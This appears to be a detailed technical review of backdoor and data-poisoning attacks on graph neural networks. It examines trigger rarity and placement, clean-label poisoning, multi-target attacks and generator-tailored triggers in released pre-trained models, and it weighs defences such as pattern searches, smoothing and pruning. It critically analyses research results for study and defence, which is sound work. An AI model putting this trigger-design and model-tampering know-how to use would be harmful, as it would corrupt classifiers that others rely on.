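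A second comparison on NCI1 also suggests that rarity is not enough. The researchers tested an Erdős–Rényi trigger of at most four nodes with density 0.8. A four-node trigger drawn at that density has about a 92% chance of containing a triangle or a ring of four, which would make it absent from the clean data too. This trigger succeeded 76% of the time against a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common GNN that weights each neighbour's value by the nodes' degrees. The pattern chosen by the rules, also placed at random positions, succeeded 96% of the time. If both triggers were absent from the clean data, something other than rarity must explain the 20-percentage-point gap.

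The rarity rule fails on DBLP_v1. The best trigger against the GCN there was a four-node pattern that occurs 33.0 times in the average target-class graph and 9.3 times in the average graph of the other class. Its success rate was 67.5%, higher than that of two patterns that never occur in the target class. This supports the second rule, but adding a typical feature of the target class could also mislead a classifier with no backdoor, and the success rate does not separate the two effects. In the main experiments, the pattern chosen using the rules, again at random positions, reached only 31.6% on the same dataset and model. Following the rules may have led to a worse pattern, since they rank absence first.

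In *Motif-Backdoor*, the researchers trained a GCN with one pattern as the trigger and then inserted a different pattern into the test graphs. A similar experiment would show what the Twitter classifier had learned. On AIDS, a dataset of small molecules, a model trained with the triangle gave the target label to 84.1% of test graphs with an inserted triangle and 84.6% of those with an inserted ring of four nodes. In both patterns, each node is connected to two others in the pattern. On PROTEINS, a model trained with one of the four-node patterns that contain a triangle had a success rate of 63.3% with that pattern and 71.8% with the complete subgraph. Although each model was trained with a single fixed subgraph, it responded to features that other subgraphs share. This strengthens the case that the Twitter classifier learned a statistical signature, but the triggers here are much smaller.

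Choosing a rare pattern makes the trigger easier to find. A defender can run the same count as the attacker and needs little data to do it. On DBLP_v1, the researchers found that average counts from 5% of the graphs differed by at most 12% from those for the full dataset. If clean NCI1 graphs contain no triangles or rings of four, a defender who flags every graph that has one will catch all the poisoned graphs without a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues decided against complete subgraphs for a similar reason.

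As evidence of stealth, *Motif-Backdoor* shows pictures of poisoned graphs, which differ from the originals by only a few edges, and reports a test in which a defence deleted the 10% of edges whose endpoints were least similar. The deletions reduced the attack's success rate by about 4 percentage points on average. Neither piece of evidence involves searching for patterns that are missing from clean data. A pattern that is uncommon in clean data but not absent from it would cause some false alarms in such a search, so it might suit a cautious attacker better.

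### Which nodes carry the trigger

Zhang and colleagues tested four ways to choose the nodes whose edges the trigger replaces: at random, by highest degree, by lowest degree, and as a densely connected group. The table gives the success rates.

| Dataset | Random | Highest degree | Lowest degree | Densest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Twitter | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
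| COLLAB | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

They favour random placement because its results are the most stable. Placement makes a large difference only on Twitter. On Bitcoin, the gap between 0.78 and 0.83 is five or six of 110 transactions, which could be chance. On COLLAB, the earlier controls suggest that the backdoor contributes a relatively small part of the success rate, so there is less for placement to change.

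On Twitter, placing the trigger in the densest group makes the attack useless. The success rate is 0.28, the same rate at which the backdoored classifier from the earlier controls passes fake users without a trigger as genuine. The densest 13 nodes in a Twitter graph probably already have nearly all of their 78 possible edges. If they have all 78, the trigger only deletes about 16 edges, and each chosen node loses two or three of its many connections.

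The result for the lowest-degree nodes is harder to explain. These nodes probably have few edges among themselves, so inserting the trigger there should add more edges than random placement does, yet the success rate was lower. A larger change to the graph therefore does not guarantee a stronger backdoor.

An average Bitcoin graph contains at least 12 triangles, so its densest group of three nodes is a triangle. If the three-node trigger was also a triangle, inserting it there would usually change nothing, and the classifier would have to label about 82% of unaltered illicit transactions as licit. That would limit its accuracy on the two equally sized classes to 0.59, but Zhang and colleagues report 0.69. Either the generator must have drawn a sparser trigger, or their method of finding dense groups must often have missed the triangles. With a sparser trigger, the attack would have worked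 by deleting one or two edges.

### Ranking nodes by their importance to the classifier

*Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Xue and Picek, 2021) uses GNNExplainer to measure how much a particular classifier relies on each node, which the node's degree does not show. GNNExplainer searches for the small part of a graph that most influences a trained GNN's prediction by optimising a weight for each edge and feature.

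The attacker first needs a GNN trained on clean data, which the original attack does not require. They run GNNExplainer on each graph they intend to poison, rank its nodes by importance, and replace the edges among the most or least important nodes with the trigger. The ranking took 0.65 seconds per graph for a GIN on a dataset of molecules.

Xu, Xue and Picek kept the Erdős–Rényi trigger and the default settings of the original attack, including a trigger size of 20% of the average graph. They used two datasets, Mutagenicity, which contains 4,337 molecules, and facebook_ct1, which contains 995 graphs of Facebook activity. The classifier sorts the Facebook graphs by whether something was spreading through the network. They attacked GIN and GraphSAGE, another common GNN. The success rates are percentages.

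| Dataset and model | Random | Most important nodes | Least important nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GIN | 98.2 | 93.7 | 97.7 |
| facebook_ct1, GIN | 100 | 95.4 | 100 |
| Mutagenicity, GraphSAGE | 79.7 | 73.6 | 82.2 |
| facebook_ct1, GraphSAGE | 64.2 | 67.2 | 69.6 |

Placing the subgraph on the most important nodes did worst in three of the four cases. The results do not show that the least important nodes are better than random ones. The largest difference in favour of the least important nodes was 5.3 percentage points on about 166 test graphs, a gap that chance alone could easily produce.

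Overwriting the most important nodes weakens the attack, even though it removes evidence for the true label from the test graph. Xu, Xue and Picek suggest that losing this evidence in training makes the classes harder to tell apart, which leaves the model less capacity for learning the trigger. Another possible explanation is that the relabelled graphs become easier to fit without relying on the trigger. If a fake user's graph is labelled "genuine" but keeps its strongest evidence of fraud, the model can fit that label only by relying on the trigger. If the trigger has erased that evidence, the label conflicts less with the rest of the graph.

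The researchers also argue that a trigger on unimportant nodes is harder to detect, but they did not test this with a detection method.

Xu, Abad and Picek (2023), in *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, point out that the 2021 paper did not test its explanations, and examine the question in a different setting. Their models label each node of one large graph (node classification), and their trigger is a set of altered feature values instead of a subgraph. On two networks of scientific papers, with ten runs per experiment, placing the trigger in the least important features gave a higher success rate than placing it in the most important ones in all four cases. The gap was 8.6 percentage points for a GCN on the Cora dataset (98.7% against 90.1%) and between 1 and 2 points in the other three.

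They then ran GNNExplainer on the backdoored models to see whether the trigger's positions were now among the most important features. They usually were when the attack had succeeded, but not when it had failed. The exception was the GCN on Cora with the trigger on the most important features, where those positions ranked highly even when the attack failed. The model had classified all these failures into their original classes, so the researchers concluded that it still recognised the original class's pattern in those features. This partly supports the idea that a trigger on important features competes with the evidence for the true label. The researchers did not test whether the same happens with subgraphs in graph classification, which they leave to future work.

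### Conflicting results on important nodes

*Motif-Backdoor* does the opposite and puts its trigger on important nodes. It selects the nodes with the highest degrees as candidates, then trains a shadow model to imitate the model under attack, using that model's confidence scores. The attack removes each candidate node in turn, measures how much the shadow model's output changes, and puts the trigger on the nodes whose removal changes the output most.

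This increased the success rate over random placement of the same pattern in all 12 combinations of dataset and model. The average gain was 7.9 percentage points, but a few large gains account for most of that average, and the median was only 2.9. The largest gain, from 31.6% to 64.6%, was for the GCN on DBLP_v1. The researchers also ran their own version of Xu, Xue and Picek's attack on the most important nodes, and it beat a randomly placed Erdős–Rényi trigger in 10 of the 12 combinations.

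Both findings conflict with those of Xu, Xue and Picek. The use of high-degree nodes also conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' Twitter result, although their other two datasets showed no difference between high-degree and random nodes. Yang and colleagues' survey describes another attack from 2021 that places the trigger by degree and by closeness centrality, a measure of how near a node is to all others.

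Trigger size might explain part of the conflict. *Motif-Backdoor* uses at most four nodes, whereas a 20% trigger has six or seven nodes on Mutagenicity and about 19 on facebook_ct1. A large trigger can overwrite most of the structure that distinguishes the classes, while a small one leaves much of it in place and may benefit from a position that strongly influences the model's prediction.

Graph density could matter too. In NCI1, the average atom has about two bonds, so adding a few edges to a well-connected atom makes a large difference and quickly affects many other nodes. In a Twitter graph, the average node has more than 30 edges, and the best-connected nodes probably already have most of their possible edges. The studies also differ in poisoning rate, datasets and models, so a fair test would vary trigger size and placement together on the same data.

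Better placement requires a shadow model, and the attacker has to query the real model extensively to build it. The researchers acknowledge that these queries, which random placement doesn't need, increase the risk of detection.

### Which graphs to poison

The original attack chooses which graphs to poison at random, so only about 24 of the 49 poisoned Twitter graphs have a false label. If these contribute most to the backdoor, an attacker who can choose would do better to poison only graphs from outside the target class, so that all 49 have false labels. Xu, Abad and Picek select their poisoned nodes this way. But doubling the number of false labels also gives anyone who checks the data twice as many chances to notice one.

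An attacker might also choose examples by how typical they are. Yang and colleagues describe an attack on node classification that groups the nodes by their learned representations and poisons the most representative ones. An attacker who cannot change labels has reasons to poison unusual examples instead.

### Keeping the true labels

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker inserts the trigger only into graphs that already belong to the target class. At test time, the trigger still has to make the classifier assign graphs from other classes to the target class. On Twitter, poisoning 5% of the training set would mean altering 49 of the 498 graphs of genuine users, about a tenth of that class.

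The trigger would then predict the label "genuine" perfectly in the training data, since the attacker would add it only to genuine users' graphs. But the model can classify these graphs correctly without the trigger, because they also contain natural evidence that the user is genuine. It soon gives the correct label a high probability *p*, and the pull on its weights, 1 − *p*, becomes small. Clean-label poisoning also lacks the relabelled fake users, from which the model in the original attack probably learned most of the backdoor.

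A fixed random subgraph is at a particular disadvantage because it has no special relation to the target class, the attacker has not optimised it to influence the model's prediction, and the edges around it vary from graph to graph. The exception would be a graph smaller than the trigger, which would keep none of its natural structure as competing evidence.

Yang and colleagues credit Xu and Picek with the first clean-label backdoor attack on GNNs, which inserts randomly generated subgraphs into graphs of the target class. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* cites earlier research showing that this attack may be ineffective against GCNs when nodes have attributes, and proposes a naturally occurring feature as the trigger instead. Attributes such as atom types plausibly make a fixed subgraph less effective as a trigger, because they give the model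 more natural evidence for classifying the graph, while the trigger changes only edges.

Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, tested random subgraphs with clean labels, though in node classification. On Pubmed, a network of medical papers, tripling the number of poisoned nodes from 100 to 300 raised the success rate only from 22.2% to 23.0%. On two larger datasets, Flickr and Arxiv, the success rate was at most 0.02%.

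They also checked how often the trigger's nodes were among those that mattered most for the prediction. On Cora, trigger nodes made up only 12.3% of the three most important nodes, which supports the idea that the model mostly ignored them. To explain why this leads to failure, Zhang, Ma and Dai derive an upper limit on the probability that a node with the trigger gets the target label:

$$P \le 2d \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{\deg\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\lVert \mu_t-\mu_y\rVert^2}{2dS^2}\right)$$

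Here *d* is the number of features, deg is the node's degree, γ is the trigger's share of the important nodes, μ_t and μ_y are the average features of the target class and the node's own class, and *S* is the largest possible feature value. The limit rises with γ, as their argument requires, but a limit on a probability is informative only if it is below 1, and on Cora it is far higher. Cora has 1,433 features with values of 0 or 1, and its nodes have about four neighbours on average. Even if the two classes differed as much as possible in every feature, the formula would give a limit of more than 600 for an average node with γ = 0.123. The evidence that ignored triggers cause the failure therefore comes from the experiments.

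Their remedy starts with the choice of examples. They train a clean model and select the target-class examples about which it is least certain, using the score

$$U = (1-p_t) - \sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where *p* with subscript *t* is the probability of the target class and the sum runs over all classes. For a genuine user whom the model gives a 0.95 probability of being genuine, the score is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. At a probability of 0.55, it is 0.45 + 0.69 = 1.14. The second user's graph has little natural evidence for its label, and the initial pull on the weights is nine times as strong (0.45 against 0.05), so the model has more reason to use the trigger.

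Yang and colleagues describe a related method for node classification that adds both a trigger and perturbations to the poisoned examples. The perturbations shift the boundary of the target class towards the poisoned data.

Zhang, Ma and Dai combine their selection rule with a generator that makes a separate trigger for each input, and report success rates of about 95% or more in their main node-classification tests. They also extend the attack to graph classification on MUTAG, NCI1 and PROTEINS, where it outperforms three other attacks, none of which is the random-subgraph attack. The selection rule does not depend on the generator, so an attacker with a fixed subgraph could use it too, though its benefit would probably be limited. When the researchers selected examples at random, the success rate fell and varied more between runs, but it also fell by a large margin when they removed the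 part of the generator's training that makes the model rely on the trigger.

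## Several fixed subgraphs in one model

An attacker with one fixed trigger can obtain only one label. In *Multi-Targeted Graph Backdoor Attack*, Khan, Miah and Bi (2026) plant several fixed subgraphs in one classifier and tie each to its own target label, so the attacker can choose a label at test time by choosing a subgraph. A later version of the paper calls the attack BadImplant.

Khan and colleagues claim to have built the first multi-target backdoor for graph classification. Other researchers had already built multi-target attacks for node classification. The poster *Multi-target & Multi-trigger Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes an attack in which different values of a trigger lead to different labels. In *Attack by Yourself* (2025), Li, Liu and colleagues use a pool of subgraph triggers to attack several classes of nodes.

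### Attaching instead of rewiring

BadImplant generates each trigger with the Erdős–Rényi model, as the original attack does, but attaches it to the graph as new nodes and keeps all the original edges. By default, a single edge joins one of the new nodes to a random node of the existing graph. If the dataset has node features, the attacker draws random feature values for the new nodes once per trigger and reuses them. Otherwise, each node's feature is its degree.

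Khan and colleagues argue that replacement distorts the original graphs, which lowers clean accuracy and makes several triggers more likely to interfere with one another. The four-person chain from the earlier example, which has a pooled value of 16 in the simplified GIN, shows how this could happen. Suppose an attacker wants a three-node path to trigger label 1 and a triangle to trigger label 2. The table lists every pooled value each trigger can produce, depending on where it is placed.

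| Trigger | Replacement | Attachment by one edge |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 16, 18, 24 or 26 | 34, 36 or 38 |
| Triangle | 26 or 36 | 44 or 46 |

With replacement, a value of 26 could come from either trigger, so the model can't assign it the right target label every time. A value of 16 is worse because the path has replaced an identical path and left the graph unchanged, so the attacker has put a false label on a clean graph. With attachment, the two triggers never give the same value in this example, because each trigger keeps its own edges and only one of its nodes gains a neighbour.

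In real classifiers, too, the edges around a replaced trigger vary and make its pattern less consistent, while an attached trigger contributes nearly the same values every time.

Attaching the trigger has become common for molecules too. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) joins its triggers to molecules by a single bond.

### Three triggers on five datasets

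The experiments use datasets with 5 to 11 classes. MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) are image collections that other researchers converted into graphs, with image patches as nodes. ENZYMES contains 600 proteins in six classes. The two Reddit datasets contain online discussions, with users as nodes, and are the only datasets without node features.

The attack uses three triggers by default. Each has 20% as many nodes as the average graph, or 10% on Reddit, where the graphs are larger. Their density is 0.8 on the datasets with features and 0.2 on Reddit. An average CIFAR-10 graph has about 118 nodes, so its trigger has about 24 nodes and 221 edges. For comparison, Khan and colleagues also ran a replacement attack with the same settings. All figures in the table are percentages for a GCN.

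| Dataset | Accuracy of clean model | Replacement: success of the three triggers | Replacement: clean accuracy | Attachment: lowest success of the three | Attachment: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.6 | 2.5, 21.9, 78.1 | 18.1 | 99.8 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.6 | 99.3, 99.0, 99.5 | 51.7 | 99.9 | 51.8 |
| ENZYMES | 59.2 | 19.8, 14.0, 75.5 | 25.0 | 89.0 | 55.8 |
| Reddit, 11 classes | 49.6 | 58.5, 87.0, 57.1 | 48.7 | 98.7 | 49.1 |
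| Reddit, 5 classes | 56.6 | 64.0, 82.3, 37.4 | 56.5 | 96.4 | 56.3 |

Attachment did better on all five datasets, though only slightly on CIFAR-10. Its success rates for the three target labels add up to between 276% and 300%. If an attached subgraph merely disturbed the classifier, the model would respond in much the same way to all three triggers, and the rates could add up to about 100% at most. This comparison provides a kind of control that single-target attacks lack.

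The same sum casts doubt on the replacement results. The three rates add up to 102.5% on MNIST and 109% on ENZYMES, so those models barely distinguished the triggers. They barely distinguished clean graphs either, since an accuracy of 18% on ten classes is close to guessing. A classifier that learns very little tends to predict the most common labels, which here are the three target labels because the attacker has added graphs to those classes.

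Interference between triggers seems too weak to explain such a collapse. At these settings, 86.5% of the MNIST training graphs keep their structure and their true label. In the original attack, poisoning 5% of the data lowered accuracy by only 3 or 4 points. Khan and colleagues wrote the replacement baseline themselves, and a problem in their code or training run could have produced the same figures. They blame the distortion of the graphs, but the same kind of rewiring lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one point.

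They suggest that replacement worked on CIFAR-10 because its nodes have five features instead of MNIST's three. The number of edges may also explain it. By the paper's counts, the average MNIST node has about 37 edges. A node that receives part of a replaced trigger would keep about 30 edges to the rest of the graph and have about 11 inside the trigger. On CIFAR-10, it would keep only about 13 and have 18 inside, so the trigger's pattern should be easier to recognise. This doesn't explain ENZYMES, where the edges inside the trigger also outnumber those outside, but the attacker there has only about 20 training graphs per trigger.

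The Reddit results are better evidence of interference. The classifiers remained about as accurate as before, so training had not failed, yet one trigger succeeded far more often than the other two. The success rates add up to 203% and 184%, so the models partly learned to distinguish the triggers.

### How the model tells the triggers apart

BadImplant's triggers all have the same size and density but must produce different labels, so the model has to learn something particular to each one. A statistical signature like the one the Twitter classifier probably learned would not be enough to distinguish them.

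On CIFAR-10, node features alone can carry the backdoor, even without a distinctive pattern of edges. Khan and colleagues tested several trigger densities, including 100%, at which every trigger is a complete subgraph. The three triggers then have identical structures and differ only in their random node features, but each still succeeded 99.92% of the time. At densities from 20% to 80%, the rates were between 99.7% and 99.95%. The high success rates on CIFAR-10 are therefore little evidence of whether a GNN can recognise several subgraphs.

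Features could also have made the comparison with the replacement attack unequal. If that attack changed only edges, as the original attack does, its triggers lacked the random features that identify an attached trigger.

On Reddit, the model can use only the graph structure, and the trigger's size and density matter a great deal. Khan and colleagues tested triggers from 1% to 20% of the average graph size at many densities on the 11-class dataset. Larger triggers needed lower densities.

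| Trigger size | Approximate nodes | Density that worked well | Average edges per trigger node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 10–20% | 1.9–3.8 |
| 10% | 39 | 10–20% | 3.8–7.6 |
| 20% | 78 | 2–10% | 1.5–7.7 |

The last column, calculated from the others, varies less with trigger size than density does, so edges per node may be the useful quantity. With triggers of 10%, all three worked at densities of about 10–20%. At densities of 25–60%, two succeeded more than 90% of the time and the third succeeded less than 40% of the time. At 60–80%, only one worked well.

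One likely reason the denser triggers fail, even though they should be a stronger signal, is that dense random subgraphs are harder for a model that starts from node degrees to distinguish. In a 39-node trigger with density 0.2, the nodes have 7.6 edges on average, and the degrees typically vary by about 32% of that. At a density of 0.6, the average is 22.8 edges and the variation is only about 13%, so the nodes in all three triggers have similar degrees. At 100% density, the triggers would be indistinguishable.

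The attacker has to find this range before the attack. Khan and colleagues chose the density of 0.2 by cross-validation, training models with different densities and comparing the results. Their attacker doesn't need to know the company's model, but does need enough similar data to train their own models.

Attachment leaves the original graph intact but adds a lot to it. On the 11-class Reddit dataset, the default trigger adds 39 nodes and about 149 edges to an average graph of 391 nodes and 457 edges, increasing the number of edges by about a third. The trigger has about 109 more edges than nodes, compared with about 66 more in the original graph. A defender could search for dense groups of nodes that a single edge connects to the rest. Using more connecting edges would hide the trigger from this search, and on CIFAR-10 it barely affected the attack's performance. With one to five connecting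 edges, every trigger succeeded more than 99.8% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by 0.75 to 1.07 points.

Khan and colleagues also recommend attaching the trigger to a random node, but their supporting comparison may mix results from two datasets. They say they compared placements on the 11-class Reddit dataset because its nodes vary widely in degree. Attaching the trigger to nodes chosen by degree or similarity gave success rates of 97.75% to 99.42% and accuracy drops of 2.46 to 2.96 points. For random placement they report success above 99.89% and a drop of 0.75 points, which matches their main CIFAR-10 result. In their main Reddit result, random placement had a success rate of 98.72% to 99.64% and a drop of 0.5 points. If the comparison does mix the two datasets, random placement has little or no advantage in success rate, though it may still preserve more accuracy.

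### The real amount of poisoned data

A poisoning rate of 5% means something different here than in the original attack. For each trigger, BadImplant poisons 5% of the graphs in every class except the target class. With ten equal classes, that is 4.5% of the training set per trigger:

$$3 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{9}{10} = 13.5\%, \qquad 10 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{9}{10} = 45\%$$

On CIFAR-10, with 45,000 training graphs, three triggers require 6,075 poisoned graphs and ten require 20,250, all with false labels. Someone who checked ten random training graphs would find at least one false label about 77% of the time with three triggers, and almost always with ten triggers.

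With a trigger for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the average success rate was 99.87%, and clean accuracy fell from 52.6% to 49.4%. The triggers can coexist in one model, but an attacker who can falsify 45% of the training data is far more powerful than the few malicious users in the original scenario. Falsifying less data may be enough, at least for three targets, since Khan and colleagues report success above 99% on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1% per trigger, or 2.7% in total.

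Their training objective complicates even that figure. For *m* triggers, the paper gives it as

$$\frac{1}{|D_{\text{clean}}|}\sum_{D_{\text{clean}}} \ell \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{|D_j|}\sum_{D_j}\ell$$

where ℓ is the error on one graph and *D* with subscript *j* is the set of graphs poisoned with trigger *j*. The formula averages the error on clean graphs and on poisoned graphs separately, then adds the two averages, so both groups have equal influence however few poisoned graphs there are. At the default rate on CIFAR-10, each poisoned graph would count about 6.4 times as much as a clean one. At 1% per trigger, it would count 36 times as much.

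A company that trains on submitted data could not use this objective, because it doesn't know which graphs are poisoned. If the experiments followed the formula literally, they tested a stronger attacker than Khan and colleagues assume, one who also controls the training program. Ordinary training on the combined data would weight every graph equally, so the attacker might need to poison more graphs to reach the same success rates.

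The success rates are more reliable. Khan and colleagues say they insert each trigger into the entire test set, which would include graphs that already belong to the target class. Nguyen and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, count only graphs from other classes. With ten equal classes, this difference in counting has little effect when success is near 100%. An overall rate of 99.89% would still mean at least 99.87% on the nine non-target classes.

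Judging by the ENZYMES figures, Khan and colleagues seem to have excluded the target class. The ENZYMES test set has 120 graphs, but none of the six success rates corresponds to a whole number of graphs out of 120. All six do, to within 0.01 points, if the denominators for the three triggers are 101, 100 and 102. Removing one class of about 20 graphs would leave about that many.

### Noise, pruning and later work

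Khan and colleagues tested whether two defences could remove the backdoors from the GCN with three triggers. One defence is a form of randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a graph and takes a majority vote. They made 100 copies of each test graph and added random noise to the node features.

On MNIST, the average success rate was still above 90% when the noise had reduced clean accuracy from about 90% to 60%. On CIFAR-10, it was around 80% when accuracy had halved. On both Reddit datasets, it stayed at about 99% at every noise level up to a standard deviation of 0.8. This is unsurprising because the noise does not change the edges. The average node in the default trigger on the 11-class dataset has a degree of 7.6, so unless the program rescales the degrees, noise of this size hardly changes them. Zhang and colleagues used a different defence, which randomly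 removes edges. These results do not show how well BadImplant would withstand that defence.

The other defence, fine-pruning, retrains the model on some clean graphs and removes neurons that are rarely active on them. Khan and colleagues used 5–10% of each dataset as clean data. Pruning until the backdoors disappeared would have made the classifier useless. On MNIST, the average attack success rate was still above 90% after clean accuracy had dropped below 40%, and on both Reddit datasets it was above 80% when clean accuracy had halved.

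No independent replication of BadImplant seems to have appeared by October 2026. According to the abstract, the code will be made public, which would let others check the replacement baseline and the training objective, and test the model with a subgraph that the attacker never planted. Work on images suggests that the last test matters. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) reports that several kinds of trigger can coexist in one image classifier, but that some also activate backdoors planted with others, in one case 93.66% of the time.

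*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) argues that multi-target attacks are harder to defend against because the associations between triggers and labels are more complex and may overlap. The closest later test of a defence, in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), found little sign of this, though it concerned node classification. The defence looks for nodes with abnormal structure and influence, which remain abnormal however many target labels the attacker uses. Against multi-target versions of two attacks, it reduced the success rates from 90.4% to 0% and from 96.0% to 2.2% while maintaining clean accuracy. The same kind of search might also find a dense subgraph attached to a graph by one edge.

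## Triggers tailored to each graph

A BadImplant attacker can choose between several subgraphs at test time, but each one stays the same whichever graph it goes into. GTA, the attack by Xi and colleagues, instead uses a generator, a small neural network, to compute each trigger from the part of the graph that the trigger will overwrite.

Xi and colleagues criticize fixed triggers, which they call universal, on two grounds. A universal trigger ignores the characteristics of the individual graph, so it should succeed less often. It also leaves the same pattern in all the attacked graphs, which a defender could find. Their experiments include two universal triggers, so both criticisms can be checked under otherwise equal conditions.

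### A backdoor in a pre-trained model

The attacker alters a pre-trained GNN and releases it. This GNN converts a graph into an embedding, the list of numbers that represents the whole graph after pooling. The victim adds a classifier that converts embeddings into labels, then trains both parts on their own data. The attacker knows neither the classifier nor the victim's training method, but has a small labelled sample from the victim's task. By default, the sample is 1% of the dataset, or 20 of the 2,000 molecules in the AIDS dataset.

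Without the classifier, the attacker can't compute which label a graph will get, so GTA works on the embeddings. It uses two losses, both based on the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between embeddings:

$$\ell_{\text{atk}} = \text{average of } \lVert f_\theta(G_{\text{trig}}) - f_\theta(G') \rVert, \qquad \ell_{\text{ret}} = \text{average of } \lVert f_\theta(G) - f_0(G) \rVert$$

Here *f* with subscript θ is the altered GNN and *f* with subscript 0 is the original. *G* with subscript trig is a graph from another class after the attacker has inserted a trigger, *G*′ is a clean graph of the target class, and *G* is any clean graph in the sample. The attack loss is small when graphs with triggers have embeddings like those of the target class, and the retention loss is small when the altered GNN gives clean graphs the same embeddings as the original does. Any classifier that learns to recognise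 the target class from its embeddings should then also give the target label to graphs with triggers.

The attacker changes only the downloaded model, so a victim who checks the graphs and labels in their own training data will find no tampering.

In each cycle, GTA first adjusts the model to reduce the retention loss, then adjusts the generator to reduce the attack loss. It measures the attack loss on the model as it would be after one or more further training steps, so the triggers suit the model that training is about to produce. It then updates the choice of subgraph to replace in each graph. About every 20 cycles, it replaces the model with one trained thoroughly for the current triggers, because small errors would otherwise build up.

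The model's update step in the published algorithm is hard to follow because it reduces only the retention loss, which is already zero for an unaltered GNN on clean graphs. This step alone would never change the model, so the generator would be producing adversarial examples for a clean model. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* describes both losses as constraints on training the altered GNN, which makes more sense, and the periodic retraining also implies that triggers influence the model. The main results don't include a test of the same triggers on an unaltered GNN, so some of the reported success may not require a backdoor.

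After the attack, the GNN no longer matches the classifier from its original pre-training task. The attacker can retrain that classifier so that the released package is as accurate as advertised.

### How the generator builds a trigger

The generator gives each node of the selected subgraph an encoding, a list of numbers that depends on the node's features and its neighbours. It then multiplies the encodings by a learned matrix and joins two nodes with an edge if the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors is at least 0.5, meaning that the angle between them is at most 60 degrees. A second learned formula converts each node's encoding into new feature values.

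Propanol and methoxyethane, two small molecules with the same atoms, illustrate the effect of tailoring a trigger to each graph. Without hydrogen, propanol is the chain C–C–C–O and methoxyethane is C–O–C–C. Suppose the attacker uses three-node triggers. In propanol, the attacker selects the last two carbons and the oxygen, and their vectors point at 0, 40 and 70 degrees after the learned matrix is applied. In methoxyethane, the attacker selects the first carbon, the oxygen and the next carbon, and their vectors point at 0, 50 and 20 degrees. These angles are invented, but the rule for edges is GTA's.

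| Molecule | Cosines of the two bonded pairs | Cosine of the unbonded pair | Trigger | Change to the edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propanol | 0.77, 0.87 | 0.34 | Path | None |
| Methoxyethane | 0.64, 0.87 | 0.94 | Triangle | One edge added |

A fixed triangle would add an edge to both molecules. GTA leaves propanol's edges unchanged and relies entirely on new features, which can take values that no real atom has. If the data describes carbon as (1, 0) and oxygen as (0, 1), the generator might produce (0.3, 1.6). The attacker can limit how many features change, but the ones that do change can still have unrealistic values.

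GTA also searches each graph for the subgraph most similar to the trigger, so that the replacement changes the graph as little as possible. The search matches the trigger's nodes to the graph's nodes one at a time and abandons a partial match once it is worse than the best complete match so far. Because the trigger and the choice of subgraph depend on each other, GTA starts with a random subgraph and then updates the trigger and the subgraph in turn. In propanol, for example, a path-shaped trigger computed from the last three atoms would fit the bonds of the first three equally well. If the search moved the trigger there, the generator would compute a new one from those atoms.

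### Does a universal trigger work less well?

Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two simpler versions. One uses a complete subgraph for every graph and optimises only its node features. The other optimises both the edges and the features, but produces a single trigger for all graphs. Both versions alter the pre-trained GNN just as GTA does, so comparing GTA with the second version isolates the effect of tailoring fairly well.

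The table shows results for an attacker with 1% of the data, with success rates in percent and accuracy drops in percentage points. For Fingerprint and Malware (a collection of Windows programs), pre-training and the victim's task use parts of the same dataset. AIDS and Toxicant are both datasets of molecules, and the attacker's GNN is pre-trained on one when the victim's task uses the other.

| Victim's dataset | Trigger | Success rate | Clean accuracy drop | Average degree difference |
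|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Universal, complete | 84.4 | 1.9 | 0.0028 |
| | Universal, optimised | 87.2 | 1.6 | 0.00056 |
| | Tailored | 100 | 0.9 | 0.00043 |
| Malware | Universal, complete | 87.2 | 1.8 | 0.00056 |
| | Universal, optimised | 94.4 | 1.2 | 0.0000061 |
| | Tailored | 100 | 0.0 | 0.000021 |
| AIDS | Universal, complete | 89.4 | 1.7 | 0.016 |
| | Universal, optimised | 95.5 | 1.3 | 0.0093 |
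| | Tailored | 98.0 | 1.4 | 0.0076 |
| Toxicant | Universal, complete | 80.2 | 0.6 | 0.014 |
| | Universal, optimised | 85.5 | 0.0 | 0.0055 |
| | Tailored | 99.8 | 0.4 | 0.0069 |

The first criticism is correct, but the advantage of tailoring varies widely. Tailoring added 14.3 points over the optimised universal trigger on Toxicant, but only 2.5 on AIDS. The AIDS test used about 300 molecules, so 2.5 points is seven or eight molecules, which could be chance. On Malware, the gap in the table is 5.6 points, but the earlier correction for programs already in the target class would widen it to about 9.

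The attacker's sample also affects how much the tailored trigger gains over the optimised universal one. Xi and colleagues repeated the molecule tests with 0.2% and 5% of the data, and with a public GCN that other researchers had pre-trained on 456,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a database of biochemical tests. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Pre-training data and victim's dataset | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
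|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicant, then AIDS | 21.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| ChEMBL, then AIDS | 17.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| AIDS, then Toxicant | 16.5 | 14.3 | 13.9 |
| ChEMBL, then Toxicant | 13.7 | 10.4 | 5.1 |

On AIDS, tailoring mostly helps an attacker who has very little data. With 5% of the data, the optimised universal trigger succeeded 97.2% of the time on the GNN from Toxicant and 100% on the public GCN, so tailoring could improve on it very little. On Toxicant, tailoring still had a clear advantage with 5%.

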